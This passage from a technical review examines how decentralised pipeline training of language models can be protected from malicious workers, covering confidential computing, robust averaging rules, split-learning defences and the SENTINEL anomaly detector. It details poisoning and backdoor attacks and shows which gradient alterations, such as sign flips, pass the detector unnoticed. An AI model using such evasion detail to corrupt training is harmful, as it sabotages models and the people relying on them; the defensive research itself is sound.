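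The studies explain the slowdown differently. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt that link. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from setting up each operation in secure mode. On Blackwell, starting a computation on the GPU also took three to four times as long. Jobs that update only a small set of weights do less computing per step, so these fixed delays take up a larger share of their time.

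Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a far larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They imitated the encryption in software because NVIDIA had not released suitable drivers. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. In ring all-reduce, each of n GPUs performs 4(n−1) rounds of encryption or decryption, each with its own tag to create or check. GPT-2-XL used 142 all-reduces per step, so each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 of these operations. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger transfers cut the slowdown to about threefold. Blackwell's encryption hardware makes the largest slowdowns out of date for GPUs in one server, but using fewer transfers should still help because each one adds a fixed overhead.

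### Whom one still has to trust

Confidential computing shifts the organiser's trust from the machine's operator to the chip makers, who control the built-in keys and the firmware. Outsiders can check little of this. NVIDIA has published some of the software, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that most parts of its GPU system remain closed. The organiser also has to trust whoever reviewed the approved training program. Attestation does not prevent an operator from switching the machine off.

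Researchers have shown that people with physical access to such hardware can break its protections. Vendors reply that their products are not meant to withstand every attack of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur, for example, promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as devices that read data passing over a memory or PCIe connection, but place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

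This exclusion matters most in volunteer networks, where the possible attacker owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. Someone who extracted a chip's attestation key could certify any program, and its messages would look legitimate until the manufacturer or organiser revoked the key. Many volunteers could not take part anyway, because confidential computing on these GPUs requires a server processor with Intel's or AMD's protection. In a company's data centre, guards and locked rooms make physical attacks harder, and attestation can protect a training run from a compromised operating system or a dishonest remote administrator.

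## Can robust averaging methods protect a pipeline?

An organiser who cannot verify the software on each machine can instead limit how far any one worker can move the result. Robust averaging does this by replacing the mean of the replicas' parameter gradients with a calculation that a few false values cannot shift very far. This gives real protection in data parallelism, but in a pipeline it applies only to the averaging within each stage, and even there a small share of workers sending false activations can defeat it.

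If five replicas report one entry of their parameter gradients as 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20, the median is 1.0 but the mean is −3.2, so a single attacker has reversed the direction of the update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every weighted sum is vulnerable to a single attacker in this way. An attacker who knows the other values can make the mean of n numbers equal any target U by sending n·U minus the sum of the others. Here the target is −3.2, so the attacker sends 5 × (−3.2) − 4.0 = −20.

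### Replacements for the mean

Below, n is the number of replicas, f is the number of attackers among them, and x(i) is the gradient from replica i.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each gradient entry separately. If fewer than half of the replicas are malicious, the result always lies between values from two honest replicas. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) introduced this rule along with the *trimmed mean*, which drops the f largest and f smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. In the example, the trimmed mean is 0.97.

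*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the gradient closest to its neighbours. Each replica gets a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖x(i) − x(j)‖², summed over the n − f − 2 gradients x(j) closest to x(i),

and the gradient with the lowest score becomes the update. For the five numbers with f = 1, each score covers the two nearest values. Both 1.0s score 0.01, the values 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878, so Krum outputs 1.0. The score leaves out distant gradients for a reason. If it covered all of them, some attackers could send remote values to drag the centre of the group away, and another could send exactly that centre and win.

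The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most two attackers (f) among eight replicas (n). It also requires the true gradient to be long relative to the noise in the honest estimates. With two attackers among eight, it must be more than 6.3 times the standard deviation of one honest replica's gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as much data. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a looser guarantee for a slightly altered Krum. The squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared deviation of the honest gradients from their mean. For three attackers among eight, that factor is 15.

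Krum discards all gradients but one. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Bulyan, a stricter method, applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients and then, for each entry, averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. It needs at least 4f + 3 replicas, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021).

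*Centred clipping* comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v, usually the result of the previous step, and limits how strongly each gradient can pull on it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (x(i) − v) · min(1, τ/‖x(i) − v‖).

With v = 1.0 and a clipping radius τ of 0.5, the −20 counts as only 0.5 below v, and the result is 0.9. No replica can move v by more than τ/n each time.

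| Rule | Condition | Attackers allowed among 8 replicas | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f < n | 3 | n |
| Krum (original) | 2f + 2 < n | 2 | n² |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | n² |
| Centred clipping | f ≤ n/10 | 0 | n |

The last row shows what Karimireddy and colleagues could prove. They say their analysis could be improved, and in their experiments the rule tolerated more attackers than the proof covers.

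These rules also need a different communication pattern from ring all-reduce, in which workers pass on running sums and never see one another's separate values. Krum is designed for a system with a reliable server that receives every gradient. With eight replicas of the 6.4 GB stage in the earlier example, that server would receive 51 GB per step.

Robust averaging rules can harm training even when nobody is cheating. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model without attackers on handwritten digits, with half of the images from one class, a quarter from another, and so on. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached at most 75% accuracy, because these rules treated gradients from rare classes as outliers. The researchers also advise caution with language tasks, where unusually large gradients are often legitimate.

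### Small lies that add up

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that attackers could get past all the defences of the time by making small changes to many entries of the gradient. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of honest gradients, then all send a value slightly to one side of the mean.

Suppose five honest replicas report 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and three attackers all send 0.5. Two honest replicas are further from the honest mean of 1.0 than the attackers are, so a rule that removes outliers would remove those two first. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.55. Krum outputs 0.5, because the three identical values are one another's nearest neighbours. The plain mean is 0.81, which is closer to the honest mean than either. In experiments, this attack has also harmed median-based and clipping rules more than undefended averaging.

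With 20% of workers corrupt, Baruch and colleagues cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. They also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

One such step does little damage, but the shifts accumulate because they all point the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps can be left with an error that never disappears, however long training continues. They therefore have each worker send a running average of its gradients, called *worker momentum*:

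m(i) = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · previous m(i).

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. The noise in honest gradients differs from step to step and partly cancels, so its variance falls to about a tenth, while a constant shift remains. In the example, the honest standard deviation drops from 0.57 to about 0.18, so the attackers' shift of 0.5 goes from 0.9 to 2.8 standard deviations.

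Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 25 workers, of which five were malicious in most attacks and eleven in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. Some error is unavoidable, though. In any single step, the squared error can be at least proportional to the share of attackers, and adding workers does not reduce it if that share stays the same.

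The method also assumes that the same workers stay malicious throughout. If different workers are malicious at different times, history is harder to use. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that a worker who turns honest may still send averages that contain its earlier false gradients. In a volunteer run like Agora, with hundreds of arrivals and departures, many workers have little history to average.

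### Adding random recomputation

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined centred clipping with random checks, so that attackers who stay within the clipping limit still risk expulsion. Their system has no trusted server. In each step:

1. Every worker computes a gradient on data that a public random seed selects, cuts it into n parts and broadcasts a hash of each part.
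2. Worker j receives part j from everyone, combines these parts by centred clipping and returns the result.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to test whether each part was combined correctly and to choose validators.
4. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the workers repeat the calculation and ban either the accused worker or the false accuser.

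The hashes prevent a worker from changing its gradient after learning that it will be checked. The hashes and the other small messages add little traffic for a large model because their size does not depend on the number of weights.

The group trained an image classifier on 16 workers, seven of them malicious. Malicious validators never reported anyone. With one validator per step and strong clipping, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough". Recovering from that attack required two validators per step, which took up an eighth of the computing power. The system usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Without attacks, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

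Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, with seven malicious workers out of 16 and one validator, and the model recovered from the attacks they tried. They did not test the hardest attack, "A Little Is Enough", on this model because the attackers would have needed an extra round of averaging in every step to coordinate. The evidence on that attack therefore comes from a small image model.

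All of this requires every worker to hold the whole model and have access to all the training data. The hash comparison also requires a recomputed gradient to match the original exactly.

### Why activations cannot be averaged

A robust rule can compare and combine the parameter gradients from a stage's replicas because they all estimate the same quantity. Activations from different replicas represent different texts, so they have no common value to estimate. In the eight-worker example, if worker (3,1) received the mean or median of h(2,1) and h(2,2), it would process a blend that represents neither text, and the last stage would score its predictions against the wrong words. The same applies to activation gradients, because each describes how the loss on one particular text would change.

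Clipping each activation towards a common centre limits what an attacker can send, but it also removes some of the information that distinguishes one honest text from another. Having two replicas process the same text instead would make their activations comparable, but it would double the computation.

Robust averaging therefore cannot begin until the replicas have computed their parameter gradients, and by then a false activation has already passed through other workers.

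### How few attackers it takes

The earlier estimate of how many paths avoid every attacker covered 13 attacked stages. The threat model of Dolatabadi and colleagues treats only the first and last stages as honest, which leaves 14 in a pipeline of 16. If 5% of the workers in each of them tamper at the same time, the share of clean paths is

0.95^14 ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

This assumes that each text goes to one worker per stage, that the choice is random and independent of earlier choices, that the attackers alter every message, and that nobody filters the messages. SWARM's routing instead favours fast workers, so attackers with fast machines would handle more than their share of the texts. In a fixed grid, the result depends on where the attackers are. With 20 replicas and one attacker in each of the 14 stages, 95% of the paths are clean if all the attackers are in the same pipeline, but 30% are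 clean if each is in a different one.

A false activation distorts the parameter gradients of every stage on its path. In the 5% case, slightly more than half of the paths therefore contribute bad gradients to each stage's average, although 95% of the workers are honest. This is more than the median can tolerate. The proof for centred clipping assumes that less than 10% of the gradients are affected, which would require less than about 0.75% of the workers in each stage to be malicious.

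Random routing further weakens robust averaging because each replica's parameter gradient combines gradients from many texts. If a replica processes ten texts per step, the chance that all ten took clean paths is 0.49^10, or less than 0.1%. Almost every honest replica therefore sends a mixture of good and bad gradients, so the median and Krum have no clean majority to follow.

An alteration does not always ruin the path it affects. Some of those that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested barely changed the loss. But robust averaging has to handle whatever damage reaches it, and it cannot trace that damage to its source, because an outlying gradient may come from an honest worker that received bad input.

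### Robust averaging within one stage

Robust averaging still addresses one attack that checks on activations miss. A worker can pass correct activations and activation gradients to its neighbours, then submit a false parameter gradient when its stage averages. SENTINEL, the system of Dolatabadi and colleagues, compares activations and activation gradients with running averages and explicitly leaves dishonest averaging to other defences. The group therefore combined it with Krum and Bulyan. They trained their 0.6-billion-weight model on FineWeb, with three of the eight workers in each attacked stage altering activations or activation gradients in various ways:

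| Averaging rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 |
| Krum | 93.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 3.873 |
| Bulyan | 85.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 3.883 |

They conclude that the robust rules had no significant effect on convergence, but the losses are 0.046 and 0.056 higher than with the plain mean, which corresponds to about 5% and 6% higher perplexity. Two unattacked runs on the same text ended with losses 0.022 apart, so some of the difference may be chance. Some real increase would be unsurprising, because Krum keeps one gradient out of eight, so each stage's update would use only 12 of the 96 sequences in a step. The detection figures are hard to compare because they fit 36 of 39 attackers caught with the plain mean and 29 of 36 with the robust rules, which suggests that the runs had different numbers of attackers.

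The experiment shows that SENTINEL and these rules can run together, but it does not show that the combination stops dishonest averaging, because none of the attackers lied at that step. Three malicious workers out of eight would also exceed the limits for both original Krum and Bulyan. The study did not run either rule without SENTINEL, so it does not measure how well robust averaging alone would handle altered activations.

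Gorbunov's random recomputation could also work among the replicas of a stage, but a validator would need more than public training data, because a middle stage's parameter gradient depends on the activations and activation gradients that its worker received. With Agora's 2,048 samples per step and eight replicas, each worker handles 256 sequences, so the validator would have to download about 34 GB. This would take about 46 minutes at 100 megabits per second, or about half a minute with Pluralis's hundredfold compression. The validator would also need signed copies of those inputs, because otherwise the worker could supply false ones that fit its gradient.

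### What split learning adds

*Split learning* is the closest relative of pipeline training for which researchers have built several defences. Clients, such as hospitals or phones, run the first layers on their private data and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. In *split federated learning*, the clients work in parallel and a server averages their copies of the first layers. A survey by Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, concludes that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training.

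Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, attacked both parts of such a model at once. Malicious clients moved their activations to 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for each class, a shift meant to stay within the normal range. They also submitted altered copies of the first layers, keeping them no further from the honest copies than the most unusual honest copy was. The test used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and an image classifier with ten classes:

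| Averaging rule | Accuracy without attack | Drop from activations alone | Drop from altered layers alone | Drop from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 72.8% | 5.6 points | 22.7 points | 37.9 points |
| Trimmed mean | 73.8% | 4.6 points | 30.0 points | 33.0 points |
| Krum | 52.1% | 5.9 points | 4.8 points | 15.2 points |

Under the median and Krum, the combined attack did more damage than its two halves did separately, added together. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the client and server parts of the model. Krum's accuracy fell the least, but it started about 20 points lower, and the attacked models all ended between 35% and 41%. An older attack tailored to the averaging rule lowered Krum's accuracy by 42.1 points, to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

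The activation attack alone caused a drop of only about five points, but this is weak evidence that robust averaging would contain the attack in a long pipeline. In this setup, activations cross only one boundary, into an honest server, so if 20% of clients are malicious, they affect 20% of the gradients. If 20% of the participants in each of 14 stages were malicious, only about 4% of paths through the pipeline would avoid them all.

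*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) compares trained copies of the model instead of judging individual activations. If at most N clients are malicious, the server divides the clients into N + 1 clusters, so at least one cluster is entirely honest. Each cluster trains its own copy from the same starting point, and the server keeps the copy with the lowest loss on a shared validation set. The clients then form new clusters for the next round. The paper reports better accuracy than ordinary split learning when attackers flip labels or alter activations or gradients.

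Discarding the other clusters wastes most of the work. A variant called Pigeon-SL+ makes up for this by training the winning cluster N more times. With 12 clients and N = 3, the four clusters take 12 client turns and the repeats take nine more. Pigeon-SL+ keeps the updates from 12 of these 21 turns, while ordinary split learning would get as many updates from only 12 turns.

The winning cluster may also contain an attacker. Park and colleagues accept this, arguing that a lower loss means a better model whatever the client intended. This argument fails for a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted, which hardly changed validation loss.

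In pipeline-parallel training, each cluster would have to be a complete pipeline. A grid of 128 workers with eight replicas has eight complete pipelines, so the guarantee would cover at most seven attackers, and each round would keep only an eighth of the training. The main SENTINEL experiments on that grid had far more than seven attackers, with two of the eight workers malicious in each attacked stage.

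Xie and Lyu (2025) argue that defences from federated learning, where every client trains the whole model, are poorly suited to split learning because they expect complete model updates. Their defence, *HealSplit*, examines the activations instead. It links each activation to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups of activations that are similar to one another but poorly connected to the rest, a pattern Xie and Lyu found in poisoned data. It then generates replacements for the suspect activations and uses a separately trained model to check that each replacement fits its label. In tests on four datasets against five types of attack, HealSplit outperformed ten other defences.

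This design suits a classifier with a limited number of classes, since any plausible activation for "cat" can replace a false one. An activation in the earlier language-model example contains about 16.8 million numbers and represents one particular text of about 4,000 tokens. A substitute would have to represent the same text for the later stages to predict its words, and producing one would mean repeating the suspect worker's computation. Detecting false activations is easier to adapt to language models than replacing them, because a checker can look for unusual activations without knowing the correct ones.

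## Can statistics on the messages reveal tampering?

Statistical checks catch most crude tampering with activations within a few steps and add little overhead, but they miss some alterations to gradients completely and sometimes ban honest workers. The most thoroughly tested check of this kind is SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues designed for pipelines. It compares each new message with a running average of earlier messages from the same stage, rather than working out what the message should have been, and bans workers whose messages are repeatedly an unusual distance from that average.

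The checker can average activations from different texts without harm, because it uses the average only as a reference point for its measurements and no later stage computes on it.

SENTINEL needs a trusted verifier between stages, through which every activation and activation gradient passes. In a SWARM-like system, the organiser's trainers act as the verifiers. The method also assumes an honest majority in each stage, honest first and last stages, and a warm-up period at the start of training in which every worker is honest.

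### From a message to a flag

During the warm-up, the verifier for a stage builds up a moving average m of the stage's activations:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · (mean of the replicas' activations at step t).

The average has as many entries as one activation. The main experiments use β = 0.9 for this average, so each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the newest messages. The verifier keeps a second average for activation gradients, with β = 0.8.

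After the warm-up, the verifier compares each new message with m(t−1). Suppose an activation has only four numbers, the average is (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 3.0) and the correct activation is (1.4, −1.5, 0.1, 3.6). A dishonest worker reverses the signs and sends (−1.4, 1.5, −0.1, −3.6). Three of SENTINEL's four distance measures give these values:

| Measure | Calculation | Correct activation | Reversed activation |
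|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | average size of the entry-by-entry differences | 0.475 | 3.275 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | average squared difference after rescaling both tensors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.045 | 3.955 |
| Sign flip ratio | share of entries whose signs differ | 0 | 1 |

The fourth, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both tensors onto random directions and compares the distributions of the resulting values. It is sensitive to changes in the overall pattern of values, wherever in the tensor those changes occur.

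What counts as unusual depends on recent history. For each measure, the verifier stores the distances of accepted messages over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles. Suppose a quarter of the recent mean absolute differences were below q1 = 0.40, half were below q2 = 0.50 and three quarters were below q3 = 0.60. The verifier flags a message if

|distance − q2| ≥ k · (q3 − q1).

With k = 1.5, a conventional choice for finding outliers, the right-hand side is 0.30, so the verifier accepts distances between 0.20 and 0.80. The correct activation passes at 0.475 and the reversed one fails at 3.275. The verifier flags a message that fails on any one measure. The range has a lower limit because a message much closer to the average than untampered messages are is also suspicious.

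SENTINEL keeps adjusting k. If too many of the stored distances fall outside the limits, it raises k by 10% at a time for activations, up to ten times, and if far too few do, it lowers k in the same way. The target for activations in the main experiments was 0.01% outside the limits. Eight replicas produce 800 distances in 100 steps, and 0.01% of 800 is less than one, so in practice the limits widen until they enclose all of them. Each limit also stays at least 15% of the median away from the median, so that the test does not become too strict when the distances vary little.

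### From a flag to a ban

Each time the verifier flags a worker, it adds one to that worker's violation count, and it bans the worker when the count reaches five. It subtracts one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately if the distance is about 100 times beyond the threshold. The reversed activation in the example lies 2.775 from the median, about nine times the permitted 0.30, so its sender would be banned only after doing this five times.

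A flagged activation would also make the honest workers after it appear to be tampering. The verifier therefore tells the verifiers of later stages to ignore anomalies in the same batch and to leave that batch out of their averages. The batch still travels to the end of the pipeline so that the workers notice nothing. On the way back, the verifiers replace its gradients with their stored average gradients. When the flagged message is a gradient, they make this replacement for all the earlier stages. The verifiers also miss a second attacker further along the same pipeline for that batch, because they are ignoring its anomalies.

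Honest activations can also shift together as the model learns. If SENTINEL flags more than half of a stage's remaining workers in one step, it treats the change as natural and clears the flags. However, the published pseudocode keeps the violations it has just counted, so a sudden natural shift could still bring honest workers closer to a ban.

### Detection by type of tampering

The main experiments repeated the unprotected runs on 128 workers with SENTINEL switched on, using the 1,000 honest steps at the start as its warm-up. A quarter of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious. Without an attack, the loss on C4 was 3.821 without SENTINEL and 3.819 with it. The results with attackers and SENTINEL on C4 were:

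| Alteration | Activations: precision / recall | Loss | Gradients: precision / recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100% / 100% | 3.809 | 100% / 100% | 3.829 |
| All ones | 100% / 100% | 3.817 | 88.9% / 100% | 3.816 |
| Random values | 100% / 100% | 3.827 | 100% / 100% | 3.818 |
| Multiplied by −1 | 100% / 100% | 3.824 | 0% / 0% | 3.893 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 100% / 100% | 3.825 | 0% / 0% | 3.990 |
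| 10% flipped | 100% / 100% | 3.822 | 0% / 0% | 3.982 |
| 30% flipped | 88.9% / 100% | 3.841 | 0% / 0% | 3.944 |
| 100-step delay | 88.9% / 100% | 3.841 | 100% / 100% | 3.826 |
| Added noise | 84.6% / 91.7% | 3.830 | 100% / 100% | 3.828 |
| Invisible noise, 90% setting | 100% / 100% | 3.836 | 100% / 75.0% | 3.968 |
| Invisible noise, 95% setting | 100% / 100% | 3.823 | 100% / 79.2% | 3.954 |
| Invisible noise, 99% setting | 100% / 100% | 3.826 | 100% / 79.2% | 3.943 |

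SENTINEL caught every attacker in eleven of the twelve activation tests. In most of them it banned the attackers after six or seven steps, where the minimum was five. The final losses stayed within 0.02 of the unattacked run, although several of these attacks had ruined the model without checks. When workers sent ones or random values in place of gradients, SENTINEL usually banned them after a single step, because those values are far larger than true gradients.

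The percentages are consistent with 24 active attackers. If so, a precision of 88.9% with full recall means that SENTINEL banned three honest workers along with the 24 attackers. The worst activation result came on FineWeb, where flipping 10% of the signs led to a precision of 51.1%, or 23 honest workers banned. In the runs without attackers, SENTINEL's reported precision was 100%, which implies that it banned nobody. SENTINEL therefore seems to ban honest workers mainly because attacks distort the averages and the messages of later workers.

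### Gradient changes that pass unnoticed

On C4 and FineWeb, SENTINEL detected none of the attackers who reversed their gradients or flipped some of the signs. On OpenWebText, it was worse than having no check, because most of the workers it banned were honest. When attackers flipped 1% of the signs, precision was 12.1% and recall was 16.7%, which is consistent with it banning four attackers and 29 honest workers. When they flipped 10%, the figures are consistent with it banning one attacker and 18 honest workers.

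A likely reason is that gradients from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel out, so their average is close to zero. For example, if the average gradient is (0.01, −0.01, 0.02, −0.01) and the true gradient is (0.5, −0.3, −0.4, 0.6), the mean absolute difference between them is 0.4525. Reversing the true gradient only changes the difference to 0.4475, and the sign flip ratio is one half in both cases. A gradient and its opposite are about equally far from a point near zero, and flipping only some of the signs also changes the distance very little. Sending zeros reduces the difference to 0.0125, which is below the lower limit, and SENTINEL caught every worker who sent zeros. Activations have a more stable average, so a change of sign moves them visibly away from it.

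Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses have a negligible effect on training, and a plot of more than 75 attack settings supports the view that more harmful attacks are generally easier to catch. The main exception is flipping gradient signs, which did about as much damage with SENTINEL as without it. That damage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the final losses varied with a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.008 when the group repeated two of the activation attacks with five random seeds each.

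SENTINEL was partly effective against invisible noise on gradients. It eventually banned at least three quarters of the attackers, but this took between 100 and 230 steps on average, and the loss still ended 0.12 to 0.15 too high. It prevented more than half of the damage that the attack caused when SENTINEL was not used.

### Mixed attacks, other models and separate machines

In a more realistic test, three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and each was randomly assigned its own method of attacking either activations or gradients. The table covers this test, several larger or longer runs, and two variants on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The mixture-of-experts and four-billion-weight runs included only attacks on activations.

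| Run | Precision | Recall | Loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6B model, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 0.6B model, C4, 30,000 steps | 76.0% | 86.4% | 3.357 | 3.347 |
| Llama-4-style mixture of experts, 0.4B | 73.5% | 92.3% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3-style mixture of experts, 1B | 94.6% | 97.2% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
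| Llama-3-style model, 4B, 176 workers | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

On C4, the first row is consistent with a ban on 36 of the 39 attackers and seven honest workers. The loss barely rose, so the three remaining attackers were probably using weak methods. In the four-billion-parameter model, nearly a third of the attackers remained, and the final loss was 0.046 higher.

In the 30,000-step run, half of the workers in each stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time. Half of the bans came within five steps of the first false message, but the average delay was 264 steps, so a few attackers lasted a very long time before being banned. Under the same conditions, a smaller GPT-2-style model's final loss on C4 was 0.097 higher than without attacks, the largest gap in the long runs.

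On a grid twice as large, with 256 workers, SENTINEL had perfect detection of random activations and of invisible noise on activations, but it caught only 25.6% of the workers who added noise to their activations. The loss under added noise ended at 3.981, compared with about 3.90 for the two attacks that SENTINEL stopped completely. The published results for this grid include no unattacked run, so the total damage is unknown.

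SENTINEL failed most clearly on the 1.2-billion-parameter model with 64 workers, where it caught none of the workers that added noise to activations or gradients. The final losses were 0.015 and 0.082 higher, respectively, than in the unattacked run. For delayed activations, recall was 100% but precision was only 37.5%. Banning every worker in the attacked stages would have given the same recall and precision, because 37.5% of those workers were malicious.

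The settings for this model may have contributed. Its activation average changed ten times more slowly than in the smaller model (β = 0.99), and the initial limits were twice as wide. Dolatabadi and colleagues chose the thresholds for each configuration in preliminary trials and expect more tuning to help. The mixture-of-experts runs reused the settings of the 0.6-billion-weight model, so some settings carry over. But an organiser would have to stage attacks on a new model to be sure that the old settings still worked.

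SENTINEL also has to work on compressed messages. In a test with 25-fold compression, the verifiers examined the compressed tensors directly. They caught all the attackers in most cases, but none of those who added random noise to activations.

The last experiment ran on 128 separate cloud machines with SWARM's changing routes. Thirty-two trainers acted as verifiers, each keeping its own averages based only on the texts it handled. They shared violation counts through a common directory so that a worker's count did not reset with each new trainer. Precision was 100% in both tests. Recall was 75% when attackers altered only gradients and 66.7% when they altered gradients or activations. Training avoided the disruption that occurred without checks. The group attributes the missed third in the second test to weak attacks, but does not break the results down by method.

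Random routing makes a missed attacker more dangerous. In a fixed grid, the attacker's messages mislead the verifiers along one pipeline. In SWARM, an attacker eventually handles texts from every trainer and can distort all their averages for that stage. The trainers might then flag the stage's honest workers. The trainers also needed to handle suspect batches differently, by sending back zeros instead of average gradients, which made training more stable.

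### What each part of the test contributes

The moving average was essential. With β set to zero, verifiers compared messages with a plain average from a single step. Recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell to 23.1% and the loss rose to 6.248. Attackers made up 24 of the 104 workers in the 13 attacked stages, which is also 23.1%, so the figures fit a check that flagged every worker. The paper describes the attack in this test as delayed activations, but the comparison figures for full SENTINEL do not match the paper's main result for that attack. Changing β to 0.6 or 0.99 mattered less. Precision was 94.7% and 90.0% respectively, although the losses ended about 0.05 to 0.07 higher than with the standard settings.

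No single distance measure was enough against mixed attacks:

| Measure in use | Precision | Recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 8.882 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 40.0% | 94.4% | 6.332 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.274 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 3.883 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 |

Adding measures improved both precision and the loss, even though each new measure adds grounds for a flag and so might be expected to raise recall and lower precision. Presumably the faster bans left attackers less time to distort the averages that SENTINEL uses to judge everyone else. The table also shows that F1 is a poor guide to harm. The normalised Euclidean distance has an F1 of 75% and the mean absolute difference 79%, yet one run ended with a ruined model and the other with a nearly normal one.

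Activations change quickly at the start of training, so when the warm-up had fewer than about 1,000 honest steps, the limits were unreliable and precision fell. Precision also fell when more than 60% of the attackers acted at the same time.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues support their claim about undetected attackers with a theorem. Let τ be a fixed detection threshold, γ the share of malicious workers in a stage, and L_Ω a limit on how fast the distance measure can change when its inputs change. If attackers alter their activations by at most ε, the measured distance grows by at most L_Ω(1 + γ)ε. The 1 comes from the altered message and the γ from its effect on the average. Tampering therefore passes if

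ε ≤ τ / (L_Ω(1 + γ)).

Multiplying this by γ and by the growth factor G(s), which limits how strongly later stages can enlarge a change, gives the largest resulting shift in the stage's parameter gradient:

ζ = γ · G(s) · τ / (L_Ω(1 + γ)).

The theorem then limits the average squared length of the loss gradient ∇L over T training steps:

(1/T) · Σ E‖∇L(θ(t))‖² ≤ (L₀ − L*)/(αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²)/α.

Here θ(t) is the weights at step t, L₀ is the starting loss, L* is a lower bound on the loss, σ² is the variance of ordinary gradient noise, and α, C and D depend on the learning rate and other training settings. Only the first term on the right shrinks as training goes on, so training approaches a point where the gradient is small but need not be zero. Halving the threshold halves ζ and cuts the attackers' part of the remaining error to a quarter.

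The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that each stage's response to changes is limited, that the tampering is small enough for a linear approximation, and that fewer than half of the workers in a stage are malicious. It also assumes a fixed threshold and gradient descent with momentum, but the experiments used moving thresholds and the AdamW optimiser. The sign flip ratio does not meet the condition on distance measures because it jumps whenever a number crosses zero.

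A more serious gap is that the proof shows only that sufficiently small tampering passes the test. To limit the harm from undetected attackers, it would have to show that any tampering that passes is small. The reversed gradient above is a counterexample. It differs from the true gradient by 0.9 per entry on average, twice the gradient's own size, but changes the measured distance by only 0.005. The theorem therefore bounds the damage from small alterations, and only the experiments provide evidence about larger ones that pass the test.

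### What the check costs

For each message, the verifier updates an average and computes a few distances, so the work grows in proportion to the number of values in the message. In the eight-worker example from the start, a trainer that follows each text through all four stages would store an activation average and a gradient average for each of three boundaries. At 67 MB each, these six averages take up about 400 MB, which an ordinary server can easily hold.

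Verifiers do not need graphics processors. For the four-billion-weight model, Dolatabadi and colleagues quote a cloud price of $1.212 an hour for each worker and $0.154 for each verifier, with eight verifiers sharing one machine. At those prices, 32 verifiers for 128 workers would add $4.93 to an hourly bill of $155.14, or about 3%. A SWARM-like system already pays for its trainers, so its only extra expense is the added computation. The paper does not report how long the checks take, so it is unclear how much they delay each message. In a system whose workers send tensors directly to one another, routing them through a verifier would also mean sending every message twice.

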